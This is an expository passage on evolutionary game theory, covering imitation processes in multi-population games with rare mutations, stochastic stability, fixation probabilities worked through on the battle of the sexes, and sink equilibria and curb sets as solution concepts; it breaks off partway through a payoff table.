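# Solution concepts for multi-population games and the long-run outcomes of imitation with rare mutations

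## Games between populations, imitation and long-run behaviour

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game repeatedly, and in which successful strategies become more common. Biologists use it to model natural selection. Economists also use it to model learning, since people can copy others who are doing better. In many of these games the players hold different roles, such as buyer and seller, or sender and receiver of a signal. A natural way to model such games is to give each role its own population, so that buyers copy buyers and sellers copy sellers.

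If people also occasionally try something at random, such a system never comes to rest. But over a very long time it spends a definite share of its time in each possible state, and those shares are a prediction about play. Game theory also makes predictions with solution concepts, which are rules that select some of a game's outcomes as reasonable, usually without reference to populations or copying. The long-run outcomes of copying and occasional experiment may match one solution concept, another, or none, depending on details of the process that may seem unimportant at first.

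### Games and equilibria

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define a normal-form game as a finite set of players, each with a set of pure strategies and a function that gives the player's payoff for every combination of all players' strategies. The game is finite if every strategy set is finite. A pure profile consists of one pure strategy for each player. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a mixed profile consists of one mixed strategy for each player. The payoffs of a mixed profile are expected values.

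A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies, and Miękisz (2018) sketches the proof in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*. In a strict Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, so any player who changes strategy alone gets a lower payoff. A strict equilibrium is always pure, because a player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the strategies in the mix.

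The battle of the sexes makes a convenient example. A man and a woman each choose between the ballet and a rugby match. Both would rather be together than apart, but the man prefers rugby and the woman ballet. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, use these payoffs, with the man's first:

| | Woman: ballet | Woman: rugby |
|---|---|---|
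| Man: ballet | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Man: rugby | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The two profiles in which they meet are strict Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own preferred event with probability 2/3, so they meet with probability 4/9.

### One population for each role

Now replace the man by a population of men and the woman by a population of women. Each population has a constant number of members, m, and each member holds one pure strategy. In the model of Veller and Hayward a member earns the expected payoff from playing in a group with one randomly drawn member of every other population. With two roles, the payoff to strategy s in the first role is

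Σₜ p₂(t) · π₁(s, t),

where p₂(t) is the share of the second population that plays t, and π₁ is the payoff function of the first role. The shares in the first population appear nowhere in the formula. If 30% of the women go to the ballet, a man earns 0.3 at the ballet and 1.4 at the rugby, and this holds whether he is the only man at the rugby or one of a hundred.

This is because men do not play against men. When a single population plays a symmetric game against itself, a strategy meets itself more often as it spreads, which changes its payoff. This doesn't happen with separate populations, so it is much easier to calculate the fixation probability, the chance that one newcomer's strategy takes over its population. Feedback still occurs over longer periods. If more men go to the rugby, rugby becomes more attractive to women, and the women's choices then change the men's payoffs.

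Veller and Hayward assume that strategies spread by copying, but they do not specify the exact rule. They require only that a strategy nobody in a population plays stays absent until somebody mutates, and that a strategy some but not all members play always has a positive chance of becoming more common. Many standard models of imitation and natural selection satisfy both conditions. Rules by which people work out a best reply violate the first, because people can then adopt a strategy they have never seen.

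In each period, each member also has a small probability μ, the mutation rate, of dropping its strategy and drawing one at random from all those available to its role. Such a mutation can represent an experiment, an error or the arrival of a new member.

Without mutation, the process can stop at any monomorphic profile, a state in which all members of each population play the same strategy. Some of these profiles are very bad. If all the men are at the rugby and all the women at the ballet, everyone earns nothing, yet nobody has a better-off colleague to copy. People who choose best replies would leave that profile at once, but imitators need a mutant to copy. The fact that imitators stay at a profile is therefore little evidence that it is good, and the long-run outcome depends on what happens after mutations.

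### Markov chains and the long run

Processes of this kind are Markov chains, which move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Suppose a chain has three states, A, B and C. From B it moves to A with probability 0.3, moves to C with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is. A and C are absorbing states, meaning that the chain never leaves them once it arrives. B is transient, since the chain eventually leaves it and does not return. Starting from B, the chain ends in A with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and in C with probability 0.4.

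A chain can also get trapped in a set of several states. Suppose the rules change so that A leads to B half the time, B always leads to C, and C leads back to B half the time. Once the chain leaves A, it moves between B and C forever. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. An absorbing state is a recurrent class with only one state.

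A stationary distribution assigns probabilities to the states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged. The chain that ends up moving between B and C has exactly one, with probability 1/3 on B and 2/3 on C. The chain with two absorbing states has infinitely many, because any division of probability between A and C is stationary. Bergin and Lipman (1996) point out in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that, in general, transient states have probability zero and the proportions within each recurrent class are fixed, but the division between classes is not. In practice, that division depends on where the chain starts.

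If the chain can get from every state to every other, it is irreducible. It then has a single stationary distribution, and the share of time it spends in each state converges to that distribution with probability one from any starting point. Mutation makes the population process irreducible, because the right mutations can turn any state into any other, so the long-run prediction is unique. The prediction is hard to calculate directly because the number of states is large. Two populations of 20 members with four strategies each have about three million joint states, of which only 16 are monomorphic profiles.

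### Stochastic stability

A unique prediction is hard to use if it depends on the exact amount of noise, so the usual approach is to take the limit as the noise goes to zero. In the earlier chain with absorbing states A and C, suppose that people make mistakes with a small probability ε. If one mistake is enough to move the chain from A to B, but moving from C to B takes two mistakes at once, the probabilities of these moves are ε and ε². The weights of A, B and C in the stationary distribution are then in the proportion 0.3/ε to 1 to 0.2/ε². With ε = 0.01 that is 30 to 1 to 2,000, so the chain spends more than 98% of its time in C. As ε goes to zero, the share of C goes to one and the share of A goes to zero, even though the chain is more likely to move from B to A than from B to C.

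A state is stochastically stable if it keeps positive probability in the stationary distribution as the noise goes to zero. Foster and Young (1990) introduced the idea in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* because the older concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that can repel a small invasion of mutants, does not account for continual shocks. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied recurring mutations in a finite population and found that they drastically reduce the set of equilibria. In Young's (1991) *The Evolution of Conventions*, a working paper published in *Econometrica* in 1993, players choose the best reply to a sample of past play and sometimes make mistakes. Young shows how to compute which equilibria survive when mistakes become rare. The order of the limits matters in this work, and *Interactive Alignment*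 (2026), a paper on the evolution of agent populations, sets it out: the population size stays fixed, and the long-run distribution is taken before the mutation rate goes to zero.

The definition does not specify the noise, and the long-run outcome can change completely depending on which noise is chosen. Suppose that in the three-state chain, people in C make mistakes at the higher rate √ε. Two simultaneous mistakes in C then have probability ε, the same as one mistake in A, and the limiting shares become 60% for A and 40% for C. If the rate in C is instead the cube root of ε, the limiting share of A is 100%. Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that if mutation rates may differ between states and vanish at different speeds, every stationary distribution of the process without mutations is the limit for some choice of rates.

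There are good reasons why mutation rates might differ, though one can object that rates chosen so carefully are artificial. Bergin and Lipman describe a coordination game in which everyone earns 8 in one equilibrium and 6 in the other, and a uniform mutation rate selects the equilibrium worth 6. They ask why people who already earn the highest payoff in the game should experiment as often as people who do not. In a large population, the better equilibrium is selected if the mutation rate near it shrinks faster than ε to the power 3/2, where ε is the rate elsewhere. A uniform mutation rate is therefore a substantial assumption, but a less restrictive one than the theorem may suggest. Bergin and Lipman accept that if all the rates are constant multiples of one another, the set of surviving states does not depend on the multiples, at least in the standard models.

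Long-run behaviour also depends on how much people lose by making mistakes. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a survey by Sandholm that shares its title with Foster and Young's article, gives an example in which 100 people choose between hunting hare and hunting stag. Hare always yields a payoff of 2, and stag yields 7x² when a share x of them hunt stag. If people choose the best reply but pick at random a tenth of the time, the population spends nearly all its time in the long run in states where at least 88 of them hunt hare. Under a rule known as logit choice, mistakes that lose more are less likely, and the population spends virtually all its time in the state where everyone hunts stag. With random picking, the outcome depends on the number of mistakes needed to abandon each choice, and abandoning stag takes fewer than abandoning hare. Under logit choice, it also depends on the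 size of the losses, and stag hunters can lose up to 5 by switching, while hare hunters can lose at most 2.

In populations of imitators there are at least two sources of noise to keep apart. One is mutation. The other is that people sometimes copy a strategy that does worse than their own, and how rarely this happens depends on the selection strength, α. Veller and Hayward work out the battle of the sexes for the Moran process, in which at each step one member takes over the strategy of another, whom it picks with probability proportional to fitness; here fitness is 1 + α times the expected payoff. For two populations of equal size m and equal α, the limit of rare mutation gives the monomorphic profiles weights in these proportions:

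- both at the ballet: 1
- both at the rugby: 1
- men at the ballet, women at the rugby: 1/(1 + 2α)^(m−1)
- men at the rugby, women at the ballet: 1/(1 + α)^(m−1)

When only mutation vanishes, all four profiles keep positive long-run probability and so are stochastically stable, including the two in which nobody meets anybody. With α = 0.1 and m = 20, the populations still fail to meet about 9% of the time. This falls to 0.004% with m = 100, and to zero as α grows without bound. Vanishing mutation therefore restricts the process to monomorphic profiles, but singling out the equilibria among them takes strong selection or large populations.

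### What would count as an answer

The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. The question is which solution concept selects exactly the profiles in the support of the limiting distribution. An answer must specify the copying rule and the vanishing noise, and answers differ in how much they establish.

The weakest useful result is inclusion, where the support lies inside the solution set. In the marriage game of Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, men and women each propose that the husband, the wife or both of them should own the couple's property. Agreement on a sole owner pays 5 to the owner and 1 to the other, agreement on joint ownership pays 3 to each, and disagreement pays nothing. All three agreements are strict Nash equilibria, but when people choose best replies with occasional errors, only joint ownership is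 stochastically stable. The set of strict equilibria therefore contains the long-run outcome, along with two equilibria that are not stochastically stable. Inclusion can also be trivial, since the set of all pure profiles contains the support of any limit concentrated on pure profiles.

Equality is the stronger claim that the profiles that keep positive probability are exactly those in the solution set. In the battle of the sexes with equal populations, equality holds for the set of strict Nash equilibria in the limit of rare mutation and strong selection.

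A complete answer would also give the weights, which are more sensitive to the details of the model than the support is. In the symmetric case, the populations spend half the time at each equilibrium, whatever their mutation rates. But with 30 men and 20 women in the same model, α = 0.1 and the same mutation rate for everyone, they spend about 57% of the time at the ballet equilibrium and 38% at the rugby equilibrium. The ballet equilibrium is most fragile on the men's side, since they gain least from it, and a larger population of men is less likely to drift away from it by chance.

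The long-run outcomes of imitation are not always Nash equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Some player always wants to change, so no pure profile is an equilibrium, and populations of strong imitators cycle through all four profiles forever. The only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing half and half, but a monomorphic population cannot be in a mixed state. A solution concept for imitation must therefore be able to select a whole set of profiles among which play keeps moving. The main candidate is the sink equilibrium, which is defined using changes by one player that do not lower that player's payoff. It is a set of pure profiles that can all be reached from one another through such changes, and no such change leads out of the set.

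## Why rare mutations reduce the process to pure profiles

The long-run weights for the battle of the sexes come from a Markov chain with four states, one for each pure profile. With 20 men and 20 women, the populations themselves have 441 joint states, because the number of men at the ballet and the number of women there can each be anything from 0 to 20. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation processes with small mutations*, justified using the smaller chain with a theorem for a single population that plays against itself. Veller and Hayward extended the theorem to games with one population for each role.

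Freidlin and Wentzell had already developed a general method for studying random perturbations of dynamical systems, but it can be complicated to apply to games with more than two strategies. Economists had mostly used it to find which states survive, by comparing orders of magnitude. Fudenberg and Imhof's method also gives the states' weights, and requires only solving a system of linear equations, one for each monomorphic state.

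### The theorem

The theorem requires Veller and Hayward's two conditions on copying: absent strategies stay absent, and any strategy that is present can spread. The first condition makes every monomorphic profile absorbing. The second makes every other state transient, because in each population any strategy that is present can take over by chance, and eventually one will.

The second condition, which is more demanding, is that even a strategy that earns less than its rivals must have a chance of spreading, though Veller and Hayward stress that the chance can be very small. This condition can fail when nobody can see some of the behaviour. Suppose two sellers would react differently to an offer that no buyer ever makes. People who learn only by watching cannot tell the two apart, so neither reaction need ever displace the other. Veller and Hayward regard this as a knife-edge case, since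 the condition holds again as soon as people talk about their strategies even a little. The theorem then applies, but if people talk very little, one reaction may take a very long time to displace the other, and mutations must be even rarer before the theorem is a good approximation.

Now suppose that members of population i mutate at the rate cᵢμ, where the constant cᵢ allows some populations to experiment more than others. As μ goes to zero, the stationary distribution of the full process converges to that of a chain on the pure profiles alone, and the weight of all other states goes to zero. The small chain has a transition matrix Λ, whose entry for a move from profile s to profile t is

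- Λ(s, t) = (m · cᵢ / |Sᵢ|) · ρᵢ(sᵢ → tᵢ), if s and t differ only in the strategy of role i;
- Λ(s, t) = 0, if they differ in more than one role;
- Λ(s, s) = 1 minus the other entries in the row.

Here |Sᵢ| is the number of strategies in role i, and ρᵢ(sᵢ → tᵢ) is the fixation probability of a single tᵢ-player among sᵢ-players while all other populations stay as in s. The limiting weights are the unique probability distribution λ with λΛ = λ. If large constants cᵢ make a diagonal entry of Λ negative, one can divide them all by the same large enough number without changing λ.

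This reduction saves a great deal of computation. For two populations of 20 with four strategies each, computing the stationary distribution directly means solving about 3.1 million equations, one for each joint state. The small chain has 16 states, and each leads to only six others. With 100 members in each population, the full process has about 31 billion states, while the small chain still has 16.

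Rare mutation has since become a standard assumption. According to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), researchers have used it widely to study reciprocity in finite populations. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) applies it to a bargaining game between two subpopulations, where each state of the chain is a pair of strategies.

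### One mutant at a time

The proof first deals with states in which some population is mixed. As mutations become rarer, the full process approaches the process without mutation, so any limit of its stationary distributions must also be stationary for the mutation-free process. Mixed states are transient in the mutation-free process, so their weight in the stationary distribution goes to zero.

Only mutation can take the process out of a pure profile. Each of the m members of population i mutates with probability cᵢμ and then picks the strategy tᵢ with probability 1/|Sᵢ|. The probability that a single tᵢ-player appears is therefore about μ · m · cᵢ/|Sᵢ|. The probability that two mutants appear in the same period is of order μ², which is negligible by comparison when μ is small. The matrix therefore has a zero for every pair of profiles that differ in more than one role.

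After a mutant appears, copying eventually makes its population monomorphic again. Fudenberg and Imhof show that the probability of this taking more than t periods shrinks geometrically in t, at a rate that does not depend on μ once μ is small. A second mutation therefore hardly ever occurs before the population is monomorphic again. For example, if two populations of 20 have two strategies each and μ is one in a million, a mutation changes someone's strategy about once every 50,000 periods. In the limit as μ goes to zero, the mutant takes over with exactly the fixation probability of the process without mutation.

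To calculate the shares of time, we can observe the process only when it is in a pure profile, since this does not change the relative shares of the pure profiles. From one observation to the next, the process moves from s to t with a probability of about μ · Λ(s, t). As μ goes to zero, these probabilities shrink in fixed proportions, and the shares of time depend only on those proportions. Halving an already small mutation rate therefore doubles the wait at every profile but leaves the shares almost unchanged.

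The limit also depends on only a small part of the copying rule. In Fudenberg and Imhof's model, the share of time the process spends in states with exactly two strategies is of order μ, and the share in states with three or more is even smaller. Two copying rules therefore lead to the same long-run distribution in the limit if they give a lone mutant the same chance of taking over from each incumbent strategy, even if they differ when three strategies are present. With several populations, how the rules behave when two populations are mixed at once also doesn't affect the limit.

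Some mutations may be impossible. For instance, people might slip from a careful routine into a careless one but never back. The full process is then not irreducible, but it can still have a unique stationary distribution, which in this example puts all its weight on the state where everyone is careless. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another proof of the theorem, and this proof covers such processes.

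### The fate of a mutant

To fill in the matrix one needs the fixation probabilities. Consider first a single population in which one member changes strategy at a time. Let fₗ be the fitness of the mutants and gₗ that of the incumbents when there are l mutants. For the Moran process, Fudenberg and Imhof use the formula

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πₗ gₗ/fₗ),

where k runs from 1 to m − 1 and l from 1 to k. The fitness ratio can change at every step. In one of their examples, a lone player of strategy 3 in a large population of strategy 1 earns about 0.1, while the incumbents earn about 1. But strategy 3 does well against itself, and once about 31% of the population plays it, it earns more than strategy 1. To take over, it must first get through a long stretch in which it does worse.

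This cannot happen with separate populations, because a mutant's payoff depends only on the other populations, which stay monomorphic until the mutant has taken over or died out. Its advantage or disadvantage therefore stays constant. Biologists call this frequency-independent selection, and population genetics already has many results for it.

In the Moran process, the number of mutants rises by one when an incumbent copies a mutant, and falls by one when a mutant copies an incumbent. From the transition probabilities in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, one can see that without mutation the first event is f/g times as likely as the second, whatever the present number of mutants. Let f/g = 1 + s, where s is the mutant's relative advantage. The denominator of the formula above is then the geometric series 1 + 1/(1+s) + … + 1/(1+s)^(m−1), and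 so

ρ(s) = (1 − 1/(1+s)) / (1 − 1/(1+s)^m).

If s is zero, every term of the series is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/m. The table gives some values.

| | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant 10% fitter than the incumbents | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| Equally fit | 5% | 1% |
| Incumbents 10% fitter than the mutant | 1.7% | 0.0007% |

Most mutants die out, even the better ones. A larger population barely reduces a better mutant's chance of taking over, but it makes a worse mutant extremely unlikely to do so. The formula is exact for the Moran process. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* points out that the similar formula for the Wright–Fisher process, in which a whole generation is replaced at once, strictly holds only for large populations and small fitness differences.

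The same simplification applies to a single population in which each member has a strategy for every role, such as a species whose members carry genes for their behaviour both as owner and as intruder. When mutations are rare, members almost never differ in more than one role at a time. Veller and Hayward conclude that the single-population and multi-population models then have the same dynamics.

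### The battle of the sexes

Let the two populations again have the same size m, and let fitness be 1 plus η times the expected payoff, where η is the selection strength, written α in the earlier calculation. When the men and the women are at different events, everyone earns nothing and has fitness 1. If the men are at the ballet and the women at the rugby, a man or woman who switches events earns 2 and gains a fitness advantage of 2η. If the men are at the rugby and the women at the ballet, a man or woman who switches earns 1 and gains an advantage of η.

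Write A for the fixation probability of a mutant with advantage 2η, and A′ for that of a mutant who goes the other way, giving up a payoff of 2 for nothing. Let B and B′ be the same for a payoff of 1. With η = 0.1 and m = 20, A is 17.1%, A′ 0.54%, B 10.7% and B′ 1.7%. Let W = m · c/2 for the women's constant c, and let M be the corresponding number for the men. The transition matrix, with the men's event first, is:

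| From / to | Ballet, ballet | Ballet, rugby | Rugby, ballet | Rugby, rugby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballet, ballet | 1 − WA′ − MB′ | WA′ | MB′ | 0 |
| Ballet, rugby | WA | 1 − WA − MA | 0 | MA |
| Rugby, ballet | MB | 0 | 1 − MB − WB | WB |
| Rugby, rugby | 0 | MA′ | WB′ | 1 − MA′ − WB′ |

The easiest way to find the stationary distribution is to look for weights on the profiles at which the chain moves equally often in both directions between any two neighbouring profiles. Such weights are stationary because every profile gains as much weight as it loses, but they do not exist for every chain.

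Between "ballet, ballet" and "ballet, rugby", the condition is

λ(ballet, ballet) · W · A′ = λ(ballet, rugby) · W · A.

W cancels. By the Moran formula, a mutant with relative fitness 1 + s is (1+s)^(m−1) times as likely to take over as a mutant making the reverse change, so A/A′ = (1+2η)^(m−1). If "ballet, ballet" has weight 1, then "ballet, rugby" has weight (1+2η)^−(m−1). Going from "ballet, rugby" to "rugby, rugby" multiplies the weight by (1+2η)^(m−1), so "rugby, rugby" also has weight 1.

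The route from one equilibrium to the other through "rugby, ballet" must give the same final weight as the other route. It does, because the weight first falls to (1+η)^−(m−1) and then rises back to 1. These weights are the four proportions given earlier.

The two equilibria have equal weight. At each equilibrium, a member of one population loses 2 by leaving it and a member of the other loses 1. Which population loses more doesn't affect the weights, because the populations are equally large and select equally strongly.

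### When relative mutation rates matter

The result does not depend on W or M, so it stays the same even if the women experiment ten times as often as the men. Any move and its reverse both involve mutations in the same population. If that population mutates more often, both moves speed up by the same factor, so if the chain made them equally often before, it still does.

This fails when the two routes between the equilibria imply different ratios of their likelihoods. In the earlier example with 30 men and 20 women, where η = 0.1, the route through "ballet, rugby" would make the rugby equilibrium (1+2η)^10, or about 6.2, times as likely as the ballet equilibrium. The route through "rugby, ballet" would make it 0.39 times as likely. No weights are consistent with both ratios, so the chain goes round the four profiles more often in one direction than in the other, and the mutation rates affect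 the shares of time. The effect is small here. If the women start to mutate ten times as often as the men, the share of the ballet equilibrium falls from about 57% to 55%.

The effect is large in matching pennies. Suppose the winner earns 1 and the loser earns 0, with η = 0.1 and 100 members in each population. A mutant in the losing population has an advantage, but a mutant in the winning population almost never takes over. Play therefore stays at a profile until a mutant takes over the losing population, which happens sooner the more often that population mutates. If one population mutates three times as often as the other, it wins about 75% of the time.

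Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with a single population of ten and three strategies, each a strict equilibrium. When all mutations are equally likely, the three monomorphic states have weights of 71.6%, 6.1% and 22.3%. If players of the second strategy mutate a hundredth as often, the weight of its state rises to 86.7%. The population still enters that state as often relative to the others, but stays there a hundred times as long.

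The standard result that constant multiples of the mutation rate make no difference is about which states survive. In the models of Mailath and colleagues and of Young, leaving one equilibrium typically takes more simultaneous mutations than leaving another, and as μ goes to zero, a difference in the number of mutations outweighs any constant factor. Here one mutation is enough to leave any profile, so all exits become rare at the same speed and constant factors remain in the weights.

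The assumption about how people pick a new strategy therefore matters too. Suppose one role has two strategies and another has four, and their populations are equally large and mutate at the same rate. In Veller and Hayward's model, mutants then try each particular change in the first role twice as often as each change in the second. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses a different copying rule, the Fermi rule, and makes every change by a single player equally likely. The two models can give different weights even when all the fixation probabilities agree.

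### Every pure profile keeps some weight

All four profiles of the battle of the sexes keep positive weight as μ goes to zero, so the theorem is not a result about equilibrium selection. The same is true of the pure profiles of any other game if selection strength and populations are finite. The process can move from any profile to any other by changing one role at a time. Each change has positive probability because the necessary mutation can occur and the mutant can take over by luck, however badly it does. The small chain is therefore irreducible, so it spends a positive share of its time in every state.

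Even profiles that contain dominated strategies keep positive probability in the limit of rare mutation. Suppose that one of a role's two strategies always gives 10% higher fitness than the other, whatever the other players do. In this limit, a population of 20 plays the worse strategy about 14% of the time, and a population of 100 does so about 0.008% of the time. If mutation is the only noise that vanishes, the stochastically stable states are exactly the pure profiles in every game, so rare mutation alone does not select a solution concept.

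Making mutations rare could select among the pure states if some of them took more than one mutation to leave. Fudenberg and Imhof discuss a model by Glenn Ellison in which an odd number of people sit in a circle and choose the best reply to their two neighbours in a coordination game. Suppose that A is the better choice when one neighbour plays A and the other plays B. A single A-player can then convert a whole circle of B-players, but a single B-player among A-players converts nobody. As mutations become rare, the long-run distribution puts all its weight on the state in which everyone plays A. Veller and Hayward's second condition excludes this kind of selection, because it gives every lone mutant a chance of taking over.

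The model therefore needs a second limit to select anything. Strong selection and large populations each work in the battle of the sexes, but with linear fitness, strong selection is not always enough. If a player's two strategies give payoffs of 2 and 1, the fitness ratio is (1+2η)/(1+η), which stays below 2 however large η becomes, so the worse strategy always keeps a positive chance of taking over. The battle of the sexes avoids this because the worse payoff is always zero. With exponential fitness, e^(η × payoff), the ratio grows without bound for any payoff difference, and strong selection eliminates every change that lowers the mutant's payoff.

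Large populations are also effective, but their exact size can matter a great deal. In Fudenberg and Imhof's three-strategy example with equal mutation rates, the first strategy has 71.6% of the weight in a population of 10, while the third has 91.8% in a population of 50.

*Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) studies this second limit for a broad class of imitation rules in a single population. It shows that every monomorphic state has positive weight at any finite population size, and gives conditions under which all the weight goes to one state as the population grows. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. For any fixed finite number of rounds, a large enough population spends nearly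 all its time defecting. But if the number of rounds is large and the population is only moderately large, conditional cooperation prevails. For some payoffs, the population then spends about two thirds of its time at tit-for-tat and one third at the fourth strategy.

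## Sink equilibria and other sets closed under better replies

Strong selection rules out changes that lower a mutant's payoff. In each remaining move, one population switches to a strategy that earns at least as much against what the other populations currently play. One can draw these moves as a directed graph and look for sets of strategy profiles that the moves can enter but not leave.

### The preference graph

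The preference graph of a game, also called the response graph or the better-response graph, has a point for every pure profile. An arrow leads from profile s to profile t if they differ in a single player's strategy and that player earns at least as much at t as at s. If the player earns the same at both, arrows run both ways. The graph keeps only the order of a player's payoffs, so a gain of 1 and a gain of 100 produce the same arrow. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys its uses.

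In the battle of the sexes, two arrows lead out of each profile where the man and the woman choose different places, because either can gain by switching to the other's choice. No arrow leads out of the two profiles where they meet. In matching pennies, the loser always gains by turning their coin over, so the four arrows form a cycle.

A set of profiles is strongly connected if one can get from any profile in it to any other by following arrows within the set. A strongly connected component is a strongly connected set that is not contained in a larger one. A sink equilibrium is a strongly connected component that no arrow leaves. Any 2×2 game with two strict equilibria, such as the battle of the sexes, has two sink equilibria, each with a single profile. Matching pennies has one, which contains all four profiles.

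*Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) introduced sink equilibria to measure how much society loses when selfish players keep changing their pure strategies, for example when routing traffic through a network. Some of these games have no pure Nash equilibrium, and mixing is often unrealistic in them. The definition works for any graph of possible moves, but Goemans and colleagues focused on best replies. The preference graph includes every reply that is at least as good as the current strategy, which can change the result.

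### Existence and minimality

Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. For any profile a, let R(a) be the set that contains a and every profile reachable from it. No arrow leaves R(a), since an arrow from a reachable profile leads to another reachable profile. If a is reachable from every profile in R(a), then R(a) is strongly connected and therefore a sink equilibrium. Otherwise R(a) contains some profile b from which a is not reachable. Then R(b) lies inside R(a) and is smaller, because it lacks a, and the same argument applies to b. Because the game is finite, the sets can't shrink forever, so the procedure must end at a sink equilibrium. Since a was arbitrary, a path leads from every profile to some sink equilibrium.

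In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) describe the mixed Nash equilibrium and the sink equilibrium as two ways to generalise the pure Nash equilibrium so that every game has a solution. The mixed Nash equilibrium allows players to randomise, while the sink equilibrium allows the solution to be a set of pure profiles.

There is an equivalent definition that does not mention paths. A set of profiles is closed under weakly better replies if no arrow leaves it. The set of all profiles is always closed, so the interesting closed sets are the minimal ones, which contain no smaller closed set except the empty one. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, use the fact that these are exactly the sink equilibria. The proof has two short parts:

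- Let H be a sink equilibrium and K a nonempty closed set inside it. From any profile in K, arrows lead to every profile in H. Since no arrow leaves K, all of H must lie in K, so K is H itself.
- Let H be a minimal closed set and a any profile in it. R(a) is closed and lies inside H, so it must equal H. Every profile in H is therefore reachable from every other, and H is a sink equilibrium.

### Single profiles and ties

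A single profile is a sink equilibrium if no arrow leaves it, meaning that any player who changes strategy alone gets a lower payoff. This is the definition of a strict Nash equilibrium. A pure equilibrium that is not strict always has an arrow leading out, because some player can change strategy without lowering their own payoff.

A game from Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, shows the difference this makes:

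| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The profile (M, R) is a Nash equilibrium, and neither strategy in it is weakly dominated. But when player 1 plays M, player 2 earns 1 from either L or R. If player 2 drifts to L, player 1 gains by moving to T, and both then stay at (T, L). Basu and Weibull argue on similar grounds that an agreement to play (M, R) would not hold. In the preference graph, (T, L) is the only sink equilibrium. If ties did not count as arrows, (M, R) would also be one. Counting ties makes sense for imitators, because a neutral mutant in a population of m takes over with probability 1/m.

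Several pure equilibria can also form one larger sink. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, discuss a 2×2 game in which both players earn 1 at three of the four profiles and 0 at the fourth. These three profiles are Nash equilibria, but none is strict. Because of the ties, the players can move back and forth between them without loss, so the three form a single sink equilibrium.

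### Selten's theorem

Biologists arrived at strict equilibria by a different route. When a single population plays a symmetric game against itself, an evolutionarily stable strategy can be mixed. Some mutants then do as well as residents against residents, but selection still drives them out because they do worse than residents against mutants. Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, proved that selection cannot drive out such mutants if opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, so an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure.

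Geritz (2011) gives a short proof that an evolutionarily stable strategy in a game with owner and intruder roles must be a strict Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone plays x as owner and y as intruder, and that against x another strategy z earns an intruder as much as y does. A mutant that plays x as owner and z as intruder then earns the same as the residents in both roles. As an intruder it always faces an owner who plays x, whether or not that owner is also a mutant, and as an owner it behaves like everyone else. Its payoff therefore equals the residents' however common it becomes, and selection never removes it. Evolutionary stability requires that selection remove it, so y must be the only best reply to x. By the same argument, x must be the only best reply to y.

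Strict equilibria are in turn evolutionarily stable, so in these games the evolutionarily stable outcomes are exactly the sink equilibria with one profile. Matching pennies therefore has no evolutionarily stable outcome. Evolutionary stability can also miss possible outcomes in games that do have a strict equilibrium. Another of Basu and Weibull's examples adds a third strategy to a version of matching pennies in which the winner gets 3 and the loser 2. If both players choose the third strategy, they get 1 each, and if only one does, both get nothing. The only strict equilibrium is for both to choose the third strategy. The four matching-pennies profiles form a second sink equilibrium, where even the loser gets more than that, and Basu and Weibull consider it the more likely agreement.

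Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in the working paper *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, faced the same gap in continuous models of selection. Because virtually only strict equilibria are stable in these models, they studied the stability of sets.

### Product sets and best replies

*Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games* (Ritzberger and Weibull, 1995) analyses product sets, which are formed by picking some strategies for each player and taking every combination of them. Under a broad class of imitation dynamics, a product set is stable if and only if it is closed under weakly better replies, meaning that no arrow of the preference graph leaves it. Each such set contains at least one sink equilibrium, because any nonempty closed set contains a minimal closed set. But a sink equilibrium need not be a product set, so the smallest closed product set containing it can be larger.

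Basu and Weibull's curb sets, short for "closed under rational behavior", are also product sets, but they need to be closed only under best replies. If all players believe that the others will stay inside the set, none of them has a best reply outside it. These beliefs may be mixed, so a curb set must also contain strategies that are best only against a mixture. Basu and Weibull prove that minimal curb sets always exist and that every curb set contains all the strategies used in some Nash equilibrium. The second result holds because the game restricted to the curb set has a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by leaving the set, since all best replies lie inside it, so this is also an equilibrium of the full game.

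Balkenborg and colleagues compare the two kinds of product set in a version of matching pennies with an additional strategy C. With one choice of their parameter, the payoffs are:

| | H | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 1 |
| T | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
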